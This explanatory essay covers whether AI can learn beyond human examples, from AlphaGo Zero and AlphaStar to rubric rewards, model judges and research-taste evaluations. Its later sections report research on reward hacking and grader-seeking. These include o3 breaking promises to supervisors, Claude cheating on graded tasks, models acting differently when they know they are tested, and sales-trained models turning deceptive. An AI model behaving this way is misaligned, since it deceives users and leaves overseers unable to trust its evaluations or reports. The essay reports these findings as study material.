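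Robotics still depends heavily on demonstrations because the internet did not provide recordings of forces and movements. Josh Gao runs Mecka AI, which pays people to wear cameras in baseball caps and touch-sensitive gloves while they work. In notes that Sequoia Capital (2026) published with an interview, Gao says that the industry is settling on about a million hours of first-person recordings of people (about 114 years of continuous video), tens of thousands of hours of data from robots, and a few hours of someone steering the robot through the actual task. Gao sells such recordings and so has a commercial interest in this mix, but the figures give a sense of scale.

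### Learning Go from nothing

The strongest evidence that a system can do without human examples comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned by studying human games, as MIT Technology Review noted in *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). It then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, knew only the rules and began with random moves.

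DeepMind's 2017 paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the older program. The paper rates the older program at 3,739 and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, at 5,185. Huang and Lin, whose firm has invested in Silver's company, attribute this improvement to removing human data.

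Most of the rise probably had other causes, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better neural network and a better training method. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which shared both but started from human games and used some hand-designed features. It reached 4,858. Under the rating system, a player who is $d$ points stronger expects to score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game. A lead of 327 points therefore means winning about 87% of games, and AlphaGo Zero actually won 89 out of 100. So a program that started from human games got most of the way there, and some of the remaining difference may come from the hand-designed features.

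DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network only to predict the moves of strong human players. This copy predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training. This is good evidence against relying on imitation alone, but weaker evidence about whether imitation is a useful starting point.

AlphaGo showed that a program that starts from human games isn't necessarily limited to human ideas. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, recounts that the program's 37th move in its second game against Lee was so odd that expert commentators took it for a mistake. The move turned out to be a key to winning. AlphaGo put the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000, but self-play and search led the program to choose it.

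### Why StarCraft was different

Two years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind went back to human examples for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. They have about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with at most 361 places to put a stone in Go.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned to play StarCraft II by imitating people in 971,000 recorded games. That alone made it better than 84% of ranked players, according to DeepMind's 2019 paper *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning against other versions of itself then took it above 99.8% of ranked players. This second stage still used human data, penalising AlphaStar for straying too far from its imitation of people and sometimes rewarding it for following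 openings from human games. DeepMind found this use of human data critical to good performance.

StarCraft games have clear winners too, so the difference is probably that a beginner learns much less from winning. A strong StarCraft strategy may require thousands of correct actions before it works, and a half-finished version is often worse than none. A crude early attack beats an equally clumsy opponent, so a program that learns only from its own wins may never discover why it should build up an economy first. It can see where long plans lead in recorded human games.

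A program can also master a long and complex video game without imitating human players, as OpenAI Five did when it beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019. But its developers still gave it a good deal of guidance about how to play, by rewarding it for intermediate steps such as gathering resources and by programming some of its decisions by hand. Its training also took about ten months.

### Why language models start from human text

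Writing a program or a proof is much more like StarCraft than like Go. The model also has no equally weak opponent to beat, so if it starts from random attempts, it may never succeed.

Suppose a problem needs a particular 20-token program, and the model can choose among 50,000 tokens at each step. Random choices would produce the program about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. Even if a trillion different programs would work, random attempts would almost certainly never find one. But if pretraining has raised the probability of each correct token to 80%, the model writes the program about once in 87 attempts, which is frequent enough for reinforcement learning to improve on.

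This explains why human text has been so valuable as a starting point, even if it is a poor guide to where a model should end up. It also suggests that developers need far fewer demonstrations once a model has been pretrained on enough text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed none after pretraining, and Cai and colleagues used only 20 at a time. No comparable result shows a system learning to write useful programs or proofs in ordinary language without any pretraining on human data.

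In principle, a system could begin with easier tasks. Some statements in Lean can be proved in a single step, so even random attempts would prove a few. Practice on those could make two-step proofs possible, then longer ones. Formal mathematics is therefore one of the more promising places to try learning without human examples. But a person or program would have to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty, and endless true statements lead to no interesting mathematics.

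Human data also contains information that an agent can't rediscover through practice alone. An agent might work out the laws of motion from its own experiments, but it couldn't deduce the English word for "apple", this year's tax rates or a patient's medical history. It would need access to people, or to what they have written, before it could do most of the work that language models do now. Needing this information doesn't imply that the agent can't become better than people.

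### A company that starts from nothing

Silver is betting that a system can learn to reach superintelligence without starting from human data. He left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to lead Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation. Cooley, its law firm, calls this Europe's largest seed financing in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), also backed the company and offers the companies it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers.

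In a Wired interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that gave AI an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. His company plans to build an agent that starts with no knowledge and discovers language, mathematics and science through its own experience in simulated environments. According to Sequoia Capital's account of an October interview, Silver thinks reasoning in human language limits AI rather than giving it a base to build on.

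Some of the people making this bet are experienced. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that three of the new cofounders worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led AlphaStar's reinforcement learning and will lead Ineffable's. They saw first-hand that learning without human examples didn't work well enough in that case, although they now have far more computing power. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company will train on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

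AI systems need a lot of experience to learn by trial and error, and they gather it slowly in the physical world. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a 2025 panel at which the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting an AI learn to steer the proton beams at CERN this way, where one bad mistake would melt the beam pipe. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and practically free, as in Go, but that physical experiments always take time and money. Silver agreed that reinforcement learning suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes before it makes big ones.

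Simulation avoids these drawbacks, but Sutton, Silver's former co-author, disagrees with relying on it. He and Javed hold the big world hypothesis, which Sequoia summarises as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent trained in a simulator can master only what the simulator's designers, or the programs they wrote, put into it. This doesn't matter for Go, because the rules fully define the game. But a simulator of biology or economics has to be built from existing human knowledge and will share its errors. The agent could still learn general skills in simulation, such as how to plan and test hypotheses, and then apply them to the real world. Perhaps the main thing Ineffable has to show is that these skills work there.

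As of November 14, the company had released no paper, benchmark result or demonstration, only an introductory note in January, according to FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026). The forecasting site's median estimate for a first technical release is November 2027. Silver was more optimistic in the October interview, predicting strong evidence within a year and superintelligence within three.

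## Do the gains reach work that cannot be checked automatically?

Lean can check a proof of any length, and a test suite can check a program, but no program can decide whether a company should enter a new market, whether an essay is good, or which experiment a laboratory should run next. Most professional work is more like these judgments than like a proof. If training on self-generated data works only where a program can check the result, AI has gone beyond human examples in mathematics, games and parts of software, but still depends on people for nearly everything else.

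The gains could spread to work that cannot be checked automatically if developers find a substitute for a verifier, or if practice on checkable tasks also makes models better at other work.

### Rubrics

To turn a rubric into a reward, the expert who writes it gives each criterion a weight $w_i$, and a model decides which criteria an answer $y$ meets. With $c_i(y)$ equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, the reward is

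$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a man writes that he has had chest pain for an hour. A doctor might give an answer 5 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 3 for asking if he is short of breath, and 2 for using plain language. An answer that plainly tells him to call an ambulance but doesn't ask about his breathing gets 7 of the 10 points, a score of 0.7.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical questions. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, it scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. Because HealthBench also grades by rubric, it may favour a model trained on rubrics. Another model wrote the training rubrics from reference answers, so the method still needed a good answer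 to each question, though as a source of criteria rather than text to copy.

A rubric gives no credit for merits its writer didn't think of, and no penalty for unlisted faults. Rewards for style can also accidentally favour habits that nobody meant to encourage. When OpenAI trained ChatGPT to have a "Nerdy" personality, it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. Users noticed the goblins because they were funny, and would probably have taken longer to notice if the training had accidentally rewarded sounding confident.

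### Model judges

A model can also judge qualities that are hard to list for each question. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to infer explanations from clues. In one test question, Brad gazes into a fountain and walks away whistling happily, and the model must decide whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained only on correct answers argued that he had seen the star reflected in the water.

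Salimi and colleagues made the correct answer only a third of the reward:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{direction}}}{3}$$

A larger model supplied the other two scores. Coverage is the share of the observed details that the reasoning accounts for. Direction is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to the explanation, 0 if it assumes the explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it is mixed. With the new reward, the model chose the penny. On 11 kinds of task that the models hadn't practised, scores averaged 2.7 percentage points higher with this reward than with a reward for correct answers alone.

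People still had to supply the answer key and choose the judge's criteria. Under this formula, a wrong answer with reasoning that satisfies the judge scores 0.67, more than the 0.33 for a right answer with reasoning that fails on both counts. The judge's assessment can therefore outweigh the key. This did no obvious harm here, perhaps because Salimi and colleagues avoided criteria that a model could satisfy just by hedging or writing more.

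Judges are often biased in a consistent direction. *DesignTaste* (2026), a benchmark of visual design, cites 2023 research on judges biased by the order of the answers, their length, and whether the judge wrote them itself. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's traits can pass to the model it trains through its scores alone. With enough optimisation, the model being trained will learn to exploit such biases, as it would with any reward model.

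The hardest test for a judge is work without an answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research and discuss their disagreements. Baig et al. kept 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may have been barely better than guessing. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

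Developers therefore still collect human judgements of this kind. Taste Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has a network of about 1,000 creative professionals who rate designs to produce preference data for AI models, according to newmoney's *Thais Castello Branco*.

### Real-world outcomes

Some work can be scored by how people respond to it, without anyone having to judge it. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. One model learned to write advertisements by imitating good ones. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward derived from how often people had clicked on past advertisements. In a ten-week trial with nearly 35,000 advertisers, the second model's click-through rate was 6.7% higher. Few studies directly compare imitation with training on outcomes for work that no program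 can check. People contributed only clicks, but the method needed a huge record of them.

The usual failure is that the score rises for the wrong reason. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to sell products to simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14%. Clicks and sales measure whether a text is persuasive, not whether it is true.

Other outcomes arrive too late to train on. Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives the example of Copernicus's 1543 theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. It implies that nearby stars appear to shift over the year, but nobody measured such a shift until 1838. His circular orbits also predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old Earth-centred model. A system rewarded for accurate predictions in 1543 would have learned to prefer the wrong theory. Astronomers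 chose the better theory using judgement that nobody has managed to turn into a reward.

### Does practice on mathematics and code transfer?

These substitutes would matter less if practising on proofs and programs also made a model better at strategy. This is plausible, because checking one's own steps and abandoning a bad approach are useful in most kinds of work.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics did not transfer those gains to other areas. They then trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone, some by reinforcement learning and some by fine-tuning on written solutions. The copies trained by reinforcement learning generalised well to other tasks, while the fine-tuned ones often lost general abilities.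 Fine-tuning also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did. One would expect this, because reinforcement learning reinforces text the model already writes, whereas fine-tuning trains it to imitate someone else's.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* when they changed the rules of a task after training. In a card game where players combine four cards to make 24, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the directions changed from compass points to left and right.

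| Accuracy under the changed rules | Before this training | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the damage here, and the gains from reinforcement learning were modest. The experiments by Salimi and colleagues also imply some transfer to unfamiliar tasks. Their models gained an average of 7.4 points over their starting scores on these tasks, which included medical questions and murder mysteries. Rewarding correct answers alone must account for about 4.7 of those points.

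However, nearly all these tests have answer keys. They show that gains from reinforcement learning can transfer from one checkable task to another. Improvement in an essay or a business plan is much harder to measure, and it should not be assumed from these results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was excellent at competition mathematics but followed instructions poorly until its developers added other kinds of training.

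Good conduct may transfer more readily than skill. OpenAI added a small share of realistic conversations to its usual reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests. Training only on health conversations reduced cheating in other fields, and training without health or science data improved scores on health tests. But a model can become more honest without getting better at tasks such as writing a business plan.

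In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells training data, says that some generalisation happens but "there are fundamental limitations". His company builds practice environments for AI developers, who would need fewer of them if skills transferred freely.

### A growing gap, or a closing one?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think forecasts of AI taking over AI research rely too heavily on tasks with a score.

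Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent worked on one question and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but when the original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers, they scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

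The two agents proposed hypotheses close to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-made datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. So part of the difficulty was knowing what to do about weaknesses that AI reviewers could already recognise.

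Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, give the best evidence for the more optimistic reading. They measured how well models choose experiments on eight research problems, such as selecting data for pretraining. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard. The score is a ratio of computing time:

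$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needed to reach a given result}}{\text{computing time the model needed to reach it}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means that it would take about 17 hours to do work on a chip that takes an expert 40. A run with the model cost about $282, while an expert's cost $9,123, including salary. Among the leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

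This result is striking because choosing experiments well is usually considered a matter of taste. But the problems came with a way to measure success. After each experiment, the model quickly received a validation score that had little random error and closely predicted the final score. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so they didn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

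On four of the problems, the model worked without seeing the score. It knew that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, so it had to build its own measure of progress. The multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts in this comparison still had the score, which makes the model look worse than it should, and with only four problems the drop could be chance. If the drop is real, much of the models' advantage depends on someone else defining how to measure success.

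Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed one.

Opus 4.8 took part in both studies. Its multiplier on TasteVal was 0.84, close to the best experts', but its papers for Kirgis and colleagues were clear failures. A weak model can't explain that difference, which more likely arose because TasteVal supplied the problem and the measure of success, whereas the researchers who wrote the two papers had spent months working out what would count as an answer. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with what human researchers later published, and found something similar. The agents were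 better at finding the directions a field was taking than at turning them into the concrete approaches people pursued.

There is good evidence that the gap exists, but much less that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would need to repeat the same open-ended test over time, and one test repeated this way suggests the opposite. A year ago, the best agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance jobs to a passable standard. The best agents now complete about 20%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

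### Learning to please the grader

Training on an imperfect judge can also teach a model to work for the judge. This can happen without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight $w$ that depends on its reward, the average level $\bar{z}$ of any trait changes by

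$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Training can make a trait more common even if the reward doesn't target it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers include reasoning about what its grader will reward, and these answers pass 60% of the time while the others pass 40% of the time. If training keeps only the answers that pass, the share with this reasoning rises from 20% to 27% in one round. A trait that never appears in the answers can't spread this way. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives a broader account of such selection pressures.

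A model that pursues its grader's approval is hard to tell from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies each of several versions of OpenAI's o3, all from a training run without safety training, on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

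An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

When vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 had far less reinforcement learning than a leading commercial model is likely to get, which might explain the difference.

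A model rewarded only for passing must still find a proof to satisfy a sound proof checker, but it can satisfy a rubric or a model judge with work that only looks right. People can catch this by reading some of the work, but rubrics and model judges are meant to reduce how much they read. Reading the model's reasoning may not help much either. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 19 of them, rewarding correct answers made the model's answers depend less on the reasoning it wrote before them.

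Such a model might also work well only when it expects a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless its prompt said it would be graded. Habits that a model learns for graded work may stay there, which would limit the spread of cheating but also of good habits.

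Developers can reduce cheating, at least of the kinds they test for. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. But the rate varies with the test, and IT Brew reports 11% for Opus 5.5 on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench. A model that is aware of being tested can also cheat more or less than it would in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about their evaluators and that respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

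### What would show that the gap is closing

The simplest evidence would be for current models to pass the test that Opus 4.8 failed, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat regularly. A pass would be more convincing if the test included dozens of papers and reviewers read human and AI papers side by side without knowing which was which. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends that researchers publish the agents' logs, every human intervention and the cost, so that others can see how much of a success was the agent's own.

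TasteVal could help answer this if Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from the experts as well as the models. If a model kept its advantage over the experts when both had to decide for themselves what counted as progress, its skill would extend beyond optimising a known number. The next step would be to let models choose the problems and see after a year or two which choices had proved productive.

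Researchers could test the substitutes for a verifier by training a model on a judge's scores and having people who did not help design the judge rate a sample of the model's work. If both sets of ratings rise together over a long training run, the judge is a usable substitute. If the judge's scores keep rising after the people's ratings have levelled off, the model is learning to raise its scores without doing better work. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend measuring the feedback's quality separately from the model's ability.

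Transfer to work that cannot be checked automatically needs an equally direct test. Developers could train a copy of a model further, using only mathematics and code, and have experienced managers compare its business plans with the original's without knowing which model wrote which. If the managers increasingly preferred the copy's plans as its training continued, training on mathematics and code would also be improving work that no program can check.
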